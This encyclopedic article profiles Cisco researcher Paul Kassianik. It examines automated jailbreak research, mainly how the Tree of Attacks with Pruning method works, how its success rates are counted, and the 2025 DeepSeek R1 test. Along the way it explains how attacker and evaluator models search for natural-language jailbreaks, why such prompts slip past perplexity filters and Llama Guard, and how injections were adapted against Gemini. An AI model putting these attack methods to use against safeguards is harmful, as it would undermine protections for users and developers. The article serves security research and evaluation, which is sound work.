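# Paul Kassianik on automated jailbreaks and AI model security

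## Paul Kassianik's career and how jailbreak tests work

Paul Kassianik is an AI safety and security researcher at Cisco, the American networking company. He works on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and especially on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce harmful content its developer trained it to refuse. In 2023 he co-wrote the paper on Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a method in which one language model searches for jailbreaks against another. In January 2025 he took part in Cisco's security test of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Later that year he was first author of the report on Foundation-Sec-8B, a language model that Cisco built for security work.

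Jailbreak testing borrows from an older practice in computer security, where companies pay testers to break into a system before criminals do. Testers usually report the results as a single percentage, and much of the confusion about them comes from what that percentage measures.

### Education and early work

Kassianik earned a bachelor's degree in applied mathematics, with a focus on computer science, at the University of California, Berkeley, according to his Cisco biography. He worked as a research engineer at Salesforce on language models that write code and on industrial time series, which are measurements, such as server load, recorded over time. The biography gives no dates and omits his next employer, but his papers provide some of the missing information.

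In September 2021, while still at Salesforce, he was the second of 23 authors on *Merlion* (Bhatnagar, Kassianik and colleagues, 2021), which presents an open-source Python library for forecasting time series and detecting anomalies in them. One of the library's techniques is to forecast the next value, compare it with the actual value, and treat a large gap as a warning. The library was designed with IT operations in mind, but the paper also mentions security, since an unusual burst of requests to a service can signal an attack.

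By 2023 he had moved to Robust Intelligence, an AI security start-up. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues' *Tree of Attacks* (2023) lists it as his affiliation. He joined Cisco when it bought the start-up.

### Robust Intelligence and its sale to Cisco

Yaron Singer, a computer science professor at Harvard, and Kojin Oshiba, a former student of his, founded Robust Intelligence in 2019. The company sold automated testing, which probes a customer's model for weaknesses before release, and what it called an AI firewall. Harvard Magazine's *Understanding AI Vulnerabilities* compares the firewall to a bouncer. It scans what users send before the text reaches the model, and it also monitors the model's replies. (The article's author once worked at Robust Intelligence, as the magazine discloses.)

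These products predate the chatbot boom. The first firewall customer, in September 2020, was the travel company Expedia, whose models predicted whether a shopper would book a room or a flight. Warner reports this in *A Robust Safeguard for Generative AI*, a profile published by Sequoia Capital, which had invested in the start-up. In January 2023 a large prospective client told Singer that language models might have made the company's products irrelevant. Oshiba then led a small team that aimed to build a working firewall for generative AI within six weeks, and within six months the whole company was working on it. A pilot with the first paying customer for the new firewall revealed that companies were exposing existing models to new security risks by fine-tuning them, that is, training them further on new data. The research team later returned to this problem.

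Sources disagree about when Cisco bought the company. Cisco's announcement, *Fortifying the future of Security for AI* (2024), is dated 26 August 2024, which explains why Harvard Magazine gives August. Cisco (2024) updated its own copy of the announcement on 24 September to say the deal was complete. A later Cisco page gives October. Cisco's quarterly results (2024) list the deal among those closed in the first quarter of fiscal 2025, which ended on 26 October, so they fit either September or October. The September update, written at the time, is the most direct evidence.

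SiliconANGLE's *Cisco snaps up AI model and data security startup Robust Intelligence* (2024) reported that the price was undisclosed, while Warner writes that Singer accepted a bid of $400 million. Cisco's quarterly filing, however, recorded a total of $225 million for the two acquisitions it completed that quarter. The filing also mentions further payments that depend on employees of acquired companies staying on. The $400 million could include such payments, but no public document gives a breakdown.

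Cisco's current AI security product is AI Defense. Cisco describes it as "runtime protection and validation", meaning a filter that works while a model is in use and a test of the model itself. It guards against jailbreaks and prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads. It is built on parts of the old Robust Intelligence firewall.

Kassianik and his co-authors study a risk that their employer sells products to reduce. In its write-up of the DeepSeek test, Cisco recommends third-party guardrails and mentions AI Defense by name. This commercial interest is no reason to think the numbers are wrong, but it matters more for judging which models the team chose to test, how alarming the wording is and what the team recommends. Not all the results favor such products. Mehrotra and colleagues found that their attack still worked on most models protected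 by the safety filter Llama Guard, though that filter is Meta's rather than their employer's.

### Publications and authorship

Kassianik is third of seven authors on the 2023 paper, after two academics then at Yale. The DeepSeek post of 31 January 2025 appears on his author page at Cisco, but its text credits six researchers from Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania, including Kassianik. His team also studied how fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training.

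Kassianik has the most prominent role in the Foundation-Sec work. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) lists him first of eighteen authors and as one of two contacts for correspondence. Five of the seven people who wrote the 2023 attack paper also signed this report, so much the same group has worked on both attacking models and building them. Two later reports covered a version that follows instructions (August 2025) and one that reasons at length before answering (January 2026). The reference list of *KaliBench* (2026), a benchmark for security tools, names him as second author of the former and sixth of the latter. In February 2026, Cisco also published his blog post on using a Foundation-Sec model to write summaries for security teams.

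He seems to have given few, if any, interviews or public talks. His views on AI security therefore have to be inferred from texts he co-wrote, and it is safest to credit their arguments to all the authors jointly.

### Safety training and guardrails

A language model learns from a huge body of text, some of it dangerous. Unless developers intervene, a model trained on text about poisons will answer questions about them. Developers deal with this in a few ways, which Mehrotra and colleagues collectively call alignment.

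Safety training changes the model itself. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes the answers they prefer more likely. If raters prefer a refusal whenever the request is harmful, the model learns to refuse such requests. The work is laborious. Mehrotra and colleagues note that OpenAI had experts from many fields write prompts by hand to expose GPT-4's failures. Mehrotra's team suggests that automated attacks could supply such prompts with less labor, and sees this as one defensive use of its method.

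Developers can also give a model standing instructions, known as a system prompt, that it reads before every conversation.

A guardrail checks a model's inputs, outputs or both without changing the model itself. The most relevant example here is Llama Guard, a seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 language model, fine-tuned to label a prompt and its response as safe or unsafe. In the tests by Mehrotra and colleagues, the target model generated its answer first, and Llama Guard then checked the prompt and answer together. If it labelled the pair unsafe, the user received a stock refusal instead of the answer. The AI firewall that Robust Intelligence sold does a similar job but also screens the user's message before it reaches the model.

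Only someone who can train a model can give it safety training, but any company that builds a product on the model can put a filter around it. This is why there is a market for filters.

### Jailbreaks and black-box access

Mehrotra and colleagues formally define a jailbreak in terms of a harmful request, the prompt the attacker actually sends, and the model's response. A prompt jailbreaks a model for a given request if the model responds to the prompt with the information requested. In their example, the request is for instructions on cutting down a stop sign. The attack fails if the model refuses, or if it explains how to make a stop sign, because that isn't the information requested.

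With thousands of responses to read, researchers usually have another language model, the evaluator, judge which of these happened. The choice of evaluator can change the results. A lenient one will count a reply as a jailbreak if it opens agreeably but contains nothing of substance, and a strict one may reject a reply that would have been useful. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore also scored responses by hand, and in the DeepSeek test Cisco's researchers had people verify what their software had marked as a jailbreak.

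Attacks also differ in what access the attacker needs. Some require the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. With them, an attacker can calculate how each small change to a prompt would shift the model's answer and use the results to work towards a jailbreak. Researchers call this white-box access, and it is possible only with models that people can download. With black-box access, the attacker can only send prompts and read the replies, as any customer of a commercial chatbot can. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that if a black-box attack succeeds, the common industry practice of keeping a model's inner workings secret has not protected it.

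Each attempt by a black-box attacker is a query that costs money and that the provider can log, so papers in this field report the average number of queries alongside the success rate. The more efficient attacks are adaptive, meaning that each new attempt is based on the results of earlier ones.

### How testers count success

A jailbreak test needs a list of harmful requests, and researchers mostly use public lists so that others can compare results. HarmBench is one of the most widely used. Cisco's DeepSeek post lists its size as 400 requests in seven categories, including cybercrime, misinformation and illegal activities. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), another Cisco report, puts the number at 510, which appears to include requests that pair text with an image. For the DeepSeek test, the researchers drew 50 HarmBench requests at random.

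The usual measure is the attack success rate, which in both the DeepSeek post and the 2023 paper means the share of requests for which the attack found at least one jailbreak.

For example, an attack might try up to ten prompts on each of 50 harmful requests, moving to the next request as soon as one works. If it breaks 40 of the requests, the attack success rate is 80%. Those 40 might take 170 prompts in total, while the 10 it fails to break take all ten prompts each, adding another 100. In that case, only 40 of the 270 prompts worked, or about 15%. The model blocked about 85% of the prompts, but the attack still succeeded on 80% of the requests.

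Simple probability explains the gap. If each prompt has a chance *p* of working, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of *n* prompts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 15%, that chance is 80% after ten attempts and 96% after twenty, against the same model. Real attempts are not independent, since an adaptive attack learns from its failures and some requests are much harder to break than others. But more attempts still raise the chance of success, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts.

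The share of requests better measures the risk from a determined attacker who wants one particular answer and has an afternoon to spare, while the share of prompts better measures how often a single hostile message succeeds. Either figure is less precise when the list of requests is short. With 50 requests, each one is worth two percentage points, and a measured 80% is compatible with a true rate of about 67% to 89% at the 95% confidence level.

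News reports tend to confuse requests with jailbreak prompts. Fortune (2025) wrote that the researchers had tested DeepSeek R1 with 50 common "jailbreak" prompts. According to Cisco, the 50 items were plain HarmBench requests, and an algorithm then searched for a jailbreak for each one. Cisco's wording makes the mistake easy, because its post calls the requests "prompts" and concludes that the model "failed to block a single harmful prompt". By the post's definition, a 100% success rate means that at least one attempt worked for every request, so DeepSeek R1 may have refused any number of other attempts.

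Cisco's researchers have not kept to one definition either. Conley and Chang sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models and reported the share that worked, which was 2.19% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. That model's rate was 11.16% when the attacker could adapt over several turns of conversation. The rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18.10% to 73.35%, but the rate for Amazon's Nova Lite fell by almost 35 points, so no fixed factor converts one kind of rate into the other. Comparing the 2.19% for Claude Opus 4.5 with the 100% for DeepSeek R1 means comparing a share of prompts with a share of requests.

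## Tree of Attacks with Pruning, an automated search for jailbreaks

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) finds jailbreaks without human help. One language model writes candidate prompts and a second one judges them. The search builds on the most promising candidates until the target model gives a harmful answer or the search reaches a set limit. Mehrotra and colleagues, including Kassianik, released the method in 2023. The version they presented at NeurIPS 2024, a machine learning conference, includes tests on two models from that year, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Developers have since retired or replaced the models in the study, so its scores reflect how well models resisted attack in 2023 and 2024.

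### Three design goals

Most jailbreaking methods of the time either took a lot of human effort or needed the target model's weights. Tree of Attacks with Pruning was designed to run without supervision, need only black-box access and produce prompts in ordinary language. Each of these properties makes an attack harder to defend against.

An automated attack can write new prompts for every request and every model, so a developer gains little by blocking jailbreaks that already circulate online. Kassianik and his coauthors add that people with no understanding of language models could use such an attack. Later in the paper, though, they defend publishing their code partly by arguing that using it takes some technical knowledge.

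Keeping a model's weights secret prevents white-box attacks, which can be stronger than black-box ones, but it does not stop black-box attacks. The study's white-box attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), did far better than TAP against one of the models.

Prompts in ordinary language are also harder to filter out than GCG's, which usually look like gibberish. A defender can catch gibberish with a perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model scores as too improbable. TAP's prompts read like something a person might write, so the filter is unlikely to reject them. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a perplexity filter at Google DeepMind in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. They set it to flag 1% of harmless text, and their best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

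### How the search works

In the main tests, the attacker model was Vicuna-13B, a small open model, and the evaluator was GPT-4. The search starts from the harmful request itself and repeats four steps:

1. The attacker model writes several new versions of each prompt still in play, taking into account how earlier attempts fared.
2. The evaluator discards versions that no longer ask for the same information. In the stop-sign example, a prompt about repairing a fallen sign would be off topic.
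3. The target model answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search.
4. If no answer scores 10, the search keeps the highest-scoring prompts and drops the rest.

Three settings limit the size of the search. The authors had the attacker write four versions of each prompt (the branching factor), kept at most ten prompts after each round (the width) and stopped after ten rounds (the depth). The first round produces 4 prompts. All 4 can survive, so the second round produces up to 16. From then on, ten survivors produce four prompts each, which makes 40 in each of the remaining eight rounds. The maximum is therefore 4 + 16 + 8 × 40 = 340 queries to the target. (The paper gives a looser limit of 400, which is simply 4 × 10 × 10.)

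Against GPT-4, the search used 28.8 queries on average. That number was low partly because many searches succeeded early. The evaluator must also have filtered out most of the attacker's prompts before they reached the target, because the average was only 66.4 even against Meta's Llama-2-Chat, where 96% of the searches failed.

These figures leave out the calls to the attacker and the evaluator, but the whole search still cost less than $3 per request. Kassianik's Cisco blog post, *Using AI to Automatically Jailbreak GPT-4 and Other LLMs*, treats the number of queries to the target as a measure of stealth, since a provider may notice a burst of queries. According to the post, TAP cut queries by 30%, from about 38 to about 29, although that drop is about 24%.

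### PAIR, the method it extends

TAP builds on PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which Chao, Robey and colleagues published in October 2023 in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. In PAIR, the attacker writes one prompt, the evaluator judges the target's answer, and the attacker uses the result to write the next prompt. This is TAP with a branching factor of one and no pruning, so the prompts form a single chain instead of a tree.

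Chao and colleagues found that PAIR worked better with many short chains of prompts than with a few long ones. Their standard setup ran 30 chains of three prompts each, for at most 90 queries. Mehrotra and colleagues compared TAP with this improved form of PAIR and identified two weaknesses in PAIR. All its chains start from the same point, so many of their first prompts use nearly identical strategies. The attacker also drifts off topic most of the time, and one off-topic prompt makes the next more likely to be off topic. TAP addresses the repetition by branching and removes off-topic prompts with a separate check.

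### Results on 50 requests

The main test used 50 requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests. Chao and colleagues had chosen these 50 to cover 32 categories. The table gives the share of requests for which each method found a jailbreak, first as GPT-4 judged it and then as the authors judged it by hand.

| Target model | TAP, GPT-4 as judge | PAIR, GPT-4 as judge | TAP, human check | PAIR, human check | Mean queries, TAP / PAIR |
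|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 56% | 80% | 68% | 23.1 / 37.7 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 60% | 74% | 60% | 28.8 / 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 44% | 76% | 58% | 22.5 / 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 78% | 88% | 62% | 16.2 / 40.3 |
| PaLM 2 | 98% | 86% | 70% | 62% | 16.2 / 27.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 81% | 76% | 62% | 12.4 / 11.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 24% | 42% | 22% | 116.2 / 55.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 94% | 84% | 82% | 11.8 / 14.7 |
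| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 4% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 66.4 / 60.0 |

TAP succeeded on more requests than PAIR, with fewer queries, against all four OpenAI models. Against Claude 3 Opus, its success rate was two and a half times PAIR's, but it also used twice as many queries. PAIR seems to have been limited to 60 queries per request, since it averaged 60 against Llama-2-Chat, where every attempt failed. TAP could use up to 340, so some of its lead on Claude may come from searching longer rather than from a better method.

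The paper also reports tests with one part of the method switched off at a time, using GPT-4 Turbo as the target. The full method succeeded on 84% of requests, with an average of 22.5 queries. Without the off-topic check, the success rate was 72% and the average rose to 55.4 queries. The success rate fell despite the extra queries because the search keeps only ten prompts per round, and off-topic ones can take all ten places.

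Without branching, success fell to 48%, even though the researchers ran this version 40 times per request and counted a success if any run worked. They repeated it because a single chain sends far fewer prompts than a tree. It used 33.1 queries on average. With 50 requests, the drop from 84% to 72% without pruning is a difference of six requests and could be chance, but the drop to 48% is too large for that. The evidence is good that branching finds more jailbreaks and that pruning saves queries, but weaker that pruning also finds more jailbreaks.

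### Guardrails and transfer

The researchers repeated the test with Meta's safety filter, Llama Guard, checking each target model's answers. TAP's success rate fell only from 90% to 84% on GPT-4 and from 84% to 80% on GPT-4 Turbo. It fell further on PaLM 2 (98% to 78%) and Claude 3 Opus (60% to 44%). On GPT-4o the rate hardly changed, but the search needed 50 queries on average instead of about 16.

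The effect is small partly because the attack adapts to the filter as well as to the model, and partly because Llama Guard missed many jailbreaks. When Chao and colleagues compared several automated judges with three human experts on 100 pairs of prompts and answers, Llama Guard failed to flag 47% of the jailbreaks.

The guardrail test also suggests that these scores are noisy. PAIR's success rate on Claude 3 Opus rose from 24% to 48% when Llama Guard was added. A filter that only blocks answers should not make a model easier to jailbreak, so the rise is probably due to chance or some difference between the runs.

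In his post on the method, Kassianik concludes that the underlying weakness has no obvious patch, and he advises companies to check inputs and outputs in real time, whichever model they use. The Llama Guard results suggest that such a check was not enough by itself in 2023, at least with that filter. The authors did not test their employer's own firewall.

Jailbreaks found on one model often failed on another. Of the 45 prompts that had worked on GPT-4, 31 also worked on GPT-4o and 29 on GPT-4 Turbo, but only 5 worked on Claude 3 Opus and none on Llama-2-Chat. Prompts found on the small Vicuna model transferred less well, with 7 of 49 working on GPT-4. These counts are generous because GPT-4 judged each transferred prompt ten times, and a single jailbreak verdict was enough to count it as a success. PAIR's prompts transferred about as well. An attacker therefore gains a lot from querying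 the target directly, which gives providers a reason to watch for repeated attempts.

### How far to trust the scores

In these tests, GPT-4 both guided the search and decided the final score. This is a problem because the search stops at the first answer GPT-4 rates as a jailbreak, even if that rating is wrong. Mehrotra and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 13%, and Chao and colleagues found 16% in their own comparison with human experts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, warn that picking the best of many answers can amplify such errors, since each new answer is another chance for a false positive.

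The human check is therefore the better guide. The authors judged the answers without knowing which method had produced each one, so they could not favor their own. By their count, TAP's success rate on GPT-4 was 74%, down from 90%, while PAIR's stayed at 60%. Averaged over the nine models, TAP's lead shrank from about 20 percentage points to 13. Its remaining lead on GPT-4 is seven requests out of 50, which could be luck, but luck is unlikely to explain why TAP came out ahead on every model.

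"Tree of Attacks" reports that GPT-4 never missed a real jailbreak. Yet in their own check, Kassianik and his coauthors counted more jailbreaks than GPT-4 did in three cases, including PAIR on GPT-4 Turbo (58% by their count, 44% by GPT-4's). Both findings can be true only if the two checks used different answers or different standards.

The search also depends heavily on a good evaluator. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 Turbo in that role cut the success rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 84% to 4%, because the weaker evaluator often marked attempts as successful too early, ending the search after about four queries. This qualifies the claim in Kassianik's post that small models without safety training can jailbreak the latest models. A small model did write the prompts, but the strong results relied on GPT-4 to judge them. Other changes mattered much less. The success rate was 82% with simpler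 instructions for the attacker and 86% with a yes-or-no verdict instead of the ten-point scale.

Fifty requests is a small set, and the researchers could have unintentionally tuned the method to it. To check for this, they generated 123 new requests after finishing the other tests. TAP's success rate on GPT-4 was 89%, almost the same as before, and PAIR's was again 60%. Tuning is therefore an unlikely explanation for TAP's earlier results. The test provides weaker evidence about other kinds of harm, because the new requests were variants of the old ones.

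Llama-2-Chat, a small model whose weights anyone could download, resisted TAP almost completely. It had no system prompt in the test, so the refusals came from its training. But resisting TAP doesn't show that the model was safe from other attacks. Mehrotra and colleagues list a 54% success rate for GCG against the same model, using about 256,000 queries per request. They took that figure from Chao and colleagues, whose updated paper reports a 2% success rate for GCG in its main test. That test used a different set of requests and Llama Guard as the judge.

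Nguyen and colleagues found an even wider spread when they ran PAIR against Llama 2 on the same 50 AdvBench requests. The success rate was 88% when they counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase, 60% when a trained classifier judged the answers, and 8% when a language model checked whether each answer was specific and convincing. A low score for Llama 2 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who or what judged the answers.

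The post also claims that "More capable LLMs are easier to break". With GPT-4 as judge, TAP did succeed more often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 Turbo. But when humans checked the results, its success rate was lower on GPT-4 (74%) than on GPT-3.5 Turbo (80%). Google's later technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives the claim some support. An adapted TAP did better against Gemini 2.0 Flash than against its predecessor, Gemini 1.5 Flash, though two other attacks did worse. The report attributes TAP's gain to the newer model's greater capability, which attackers using natural language can exploit.

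### Training data and later use

Mehrotra and colleagues had suggested that automated attacks could supply data for safety training, and Google DeepMind did something similar for Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues were studying prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, so they adapted TAP to search for hidden instructions that would make Gemini leak private data, such as a passport number. They started from the results of this attack and two others, generated thousands more examples, and trained the model to ignore the planted instructions and carry on with the user's task.

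The training helped, but unevenly. The success rate here is how often the single best injection worked across many test conversations. TAP's rate fell from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5 when the injection arrived by email, but only from 100% to 94.6% when it arrived in a calendar event. The training data had covered the email tool but not the calendar tool. An attack that added random characters still dropped from 98.6% to zero in the calendar test, so the training generalized to some attacks but not to TAP's natural-language ones. Adding a plain warning to the prompt brought TAP's calendar rate down to 6.2%.

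The same study shows why a test should include a new search for attacks. The success rate of a fixed collection of injections that the team had developed on Gemini 2.0 fell from 92% to 18% on Gemini 2.5. If the researchers had stopped there, they would have thought Gemini 2.5 much safer than it was.

Researchers still use TAP as a standard of comparison. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used it to represent black-box attacks and GCG to represent white-box ones. They tested AI agents, which use tools such as email on a person's behalf, and counted an attack as successful if the agent actually carried out the planted instruction. This check doesn't rely on a language model's judgment, so it avoids the main weakness of the original TAP study. TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, compared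 with 24.1% for GCG. It succeeded only about 5% of the time against OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5, and injections developed on the small open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

A baseline is only informative if its settings are known. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that different configurations of PAIR succeed on different requests, so together they succeed on more requests than the best single configuration. Its authors expect the same of TAP. The choice of attacker model clearly matters. Hofer and colleagues found that stronger models wrote more effective injections, although some with safety training refused to write any.

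## The DeepSeek R1 test of January 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in writing before it answers. It did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on math and coding tests, reportedly cost only about $6 million to train, and had weights that anyone could download. Eleven days after the release, Cisco reported that R1 had complied with all 50 harmful requests in a jailbreak test. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B complied with 48 of the 50 in the same test, but that result got much less attention.

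### Design and results

The researchers drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench and ran an automated attack with each one against six models. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper dated four days after the post, adds that the researchers' standard settings allowed up to 240 prompts per request. HarmBench's automated judge scored the answers, and the researchers checked every apparent jailbreak by hand to remove false positives. The assessment cost less than $50, or less than 17 cents per request for each model if that total covers all six.

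The team ran the target models at temperature 0. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At 0 the model always picks the most likely word, so the same prompt should get the same answer each time, which makes results easier to reproduce. Cisco also calls 0 the most conservative setting, but that is less clear. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) tried 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures and found that the average success rate of a single attempt hardly changed except at the highest temperatures. Above 0, however, a prompt that fails once may work the next time, so an attacker can gain by resending it.

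The table gives the attack success rates from the post's chart, with the 95% confidence interval that follows from a sample of 50.

| Model | Developer | Attack success rate | Requests broken | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 100% | 50 | 93% to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 96% | 48 | 86% to 99.5% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 86% | 43 | 73% to 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 64% | 32 | 49% to 77% |
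| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 36% | 18 | 23% to 51% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 26% | 13 | 15% to 40% |

R1 could have refused some attempts and still reached 100%, because one success in up to 240 attempts was enough to count a request as broken. The post describes R1's failures as "affirmative" answers, which are not necessarily useful ones. One reader asked in the comments whether R1's answers to the illegal requests were correct, but the post does not cover this.

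### What 50 requests can show

R1's true attack success rate could be below 100% even though all 50 requests succeeded. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 50 successes in 50 attempts is *p*⁵⁰, which drops to 2.5% when *p* is about 93%, the lower end of R1's interval. Llama's interval overlaps with most of R1's.

A direct comparison also does not show that R1 was easier to jailbreak than Llama. Assuming they faced the same 50 requests, the two models differed on only two, which Llama resisted and R1 did not. If the models were equally easy to jailbreak, there would be a one in four chance of both differences going that way. GPT-4o resisted seven requests that R1 did not, which is harder to attribute to chance, and the gaps between R1 and the other three models are far too large to be chance. R1 was clearly among the easiest models to jailbreak, but Cisco's statement that R1's result "contrasts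 starkly with other leading models" is wrong for Llama.

The conditions also differed between models. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that researchers can meaningfully compare two success rates if both describe comparable things and measure them accurately. They give the example of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one. A larger sample would not make that comparison valid. In the Cisco test, the researchers ran Llama without Llama Guard. The OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models were available only through online services, which may screen incoming or outgoing messages. A low score for one of those models may therefore be partly due to a filter, not just safety training.

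### Did cheap training weaken R1?

To explain the result, Cisco suggested in its post that DeepSeek's cost-efficient training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The methods it named were reinforcement learning, chain-of-thought self-evaluation (in which the model checks its own written reasoning) and distillation (in which a large model trains a smaller one). Sabbaghi and colleagues make almost the same claim in their paper.

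The test could not show this, because the researchers compared finished models from different companies. To find out how a training method affects safety, they would have needed two versions of one model, one trained with the method and one without. Some of their results also fit the explanation badly. OpenAI's o1-preview is a reasoning model too but was much harder to jailbreak than R1, while Llama 3.1 405B, which is not a reasoning model, did almost as badly as R1. Distillation can't have weakened the full-size R1, since according to the post DeepSeek used distillation to make smaller models from it. A commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that DeepSeek had put little effort into safety.

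Later studies came closer to a fair comparison by testing R1 alongside DeepSeek-V3, a conventional model of the same size. Zhou, Liu and colleagues, including two Cisco researchers, found mixed results in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025). On AirBench, a large set of requests that break government rules or company policies, R1 responded safely 51.6% of the time and V3 38.8%. R1 did worse than V3 on requests for help with cyberattacks (7.4% against 14.6%), and the gap was wider in a test of whether a model would write and run harmful code (49.6% against 82.2%). OpenAI's o3-mini, also a reasoning model, was much safer than either on all three tests.

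Zhou and colleagues also noticed that a conventional model usually refuses straight away, while R1 tends to refuse only if its written reasoning considers safety and concludes that the request is harmful. When R1 and V3 both gave unsafe answers, R1's received higher automated ratings for helpfulness to the person asking, a difference that a success rate does not measure.

The best support for Cisco's explanation comes from a smaller model, R1-70b, which DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into Meta's Llama 3.3. It was less safe than the original Llama on all four of the study's tests of harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the extra training undid some of Llama's safety training, and that R1 itself never had enough.

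*Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) compared three reasoning models with conventional counterparts, using 35 types of attack. Overall, attacks succeeded slightly less often against R1 than against V3 (34.9% against 39.1%). But attacks generated by TAP succeeded 81.5% of the time against R1 and only 3.7% against V3. TAP also succeeded more often against the reasoning model in the pair of Alibaba's Qwen models (81.5% against 40.7%), but less often against a reasoning model based on Llama than against its counterpart (25.9% against 48.1%). All six TAP percentages match a whole number of successes out of 27. At that sample size, the Llama difference could be chance, but the difference between 22 successes against R1 and one against V3 is too large to be.

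The pairs are not perfectly matched. NVIDIA, not Meta, made the Llama-based reasoning model, and the version of V3 that the paper links to dates from March 2025, after R1's release. In a later Cisco report, Conley and Chang made a cleaner comparison by testing xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off and on. With reasoning on, the attack success rate fell from 88.30% to 43.47% when the attacker could adapt over several messages, and from 34.15% to 23.98% for single prompts.

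Reasoning does not by itself make a model unsafe. R1 seems to have been more vulnerable than V3 to automated searches like Cisco's, and too little safety training is a plausible reason. None of these studies measured the effect of a small budget. If DeepSeek saved money by cutting back on safety training, its low spending contributed to R1's vulnerability, but through that cutback rather than through the cheaper methods that Cisco listed.

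### The companion paper

The attack in "Adversarial Reasoning" scores partial progress, whereas earlier attacks, according to the paper, measured only success or failure. The paper gives the same success rates as the post's chart for Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama, but for o1-preview it gives 56% and the chart gives 26%.

Neither document explains the difference between the paper's 28 requests and the post's 13, which is too large to be chance. The paper also lists weaker versions of the attack, which succeeded on between 6% and 30% of requests to o1-preview, but none scored exactly 26%. The post may have used an earlier run for that one model. With the paper's figure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaces o1-preview as the most resistant of the six models, and the gap between R1 and o1-preview shrinks from 74 percentage points to 44.

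| Target model | TAP | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 90% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28% | 36% |
| o1-preview | 20% | 56% |
| Cygnet | 0% | 2% |

The new attack's lead over TAP is clearly more than chance only on o1-preview. The researchers did not run TAP or any other attack on R1 because they lacked the time and resources, so the 100% attack success rate on R1 may be due more to R1 than to the strength of the new method.

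Cygnet, a variant of Llama 3 with extra training against attacks and a strict safety filter, complied with one request out of 50. Llama 3.1 405B, from the same family, complied with 48, so developers did not have to accept Llama's weakness. However, a model can also have a low attack success rate because it refuses too much. Zhou and colleagues checked for this with 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous. The safest model in their study, o3-mini, fully refused 7.2% of them, compared with 3.2% for R1.

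Sabbaghi and colleagues also showed how much an attack's success rate depends on the attacker model. They ran TAP against Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model, with either Vicuna-13B or the stronger Mixtral-8x7B writing the prompts. TAP succeeded on 18% of requests with Vicuna and 76% with Mixtral. The same switch raised PAIR's success rate from 20% to 66%.

The new attack broke 64% of requests using Vicuna, almost as many as PAIR did using Mixtral, so more searching had made up for Vicuna being the weaker attacker. OpenAI had used the o1 models' ability to reason before answering to improve their refusals, and those models resisted automated attacks better than earlier ones. Sabbaghi and colleagues use their Vicuna result to argue that attackers can spend extra computation too. In a test on Llama-2-7B, their attack found 37% of its jailbreaks after the third round of searching, while PAIR found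 only 11% of its jailbreaks that late.

This shows that a well-guided attacker gains from more computation, but not that attackers gain more than defenders. The researchers varied the attacker's effort but not how long the target reasoned. The Grok results suggest that defenders can gain a lot too. Attackers do have a cost advantage, since they can concentrate their spending on one request, while a provider that relies on longer reasoning has to pay for it on ordinary messages too.

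### Press coverage and the US government's evaluation

Much of the press coverage compared R1's 100% attack success rate with o1-preview's 26%. Fortune's *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) reported those two numbers but left out Llama's 96%. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* gave only a range, 36% to 96%, for the other four models and quoted the claim about training without comment. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* turned Cisco's "may have compromised" into an argument that a smaller budget had compromised the model's safety.

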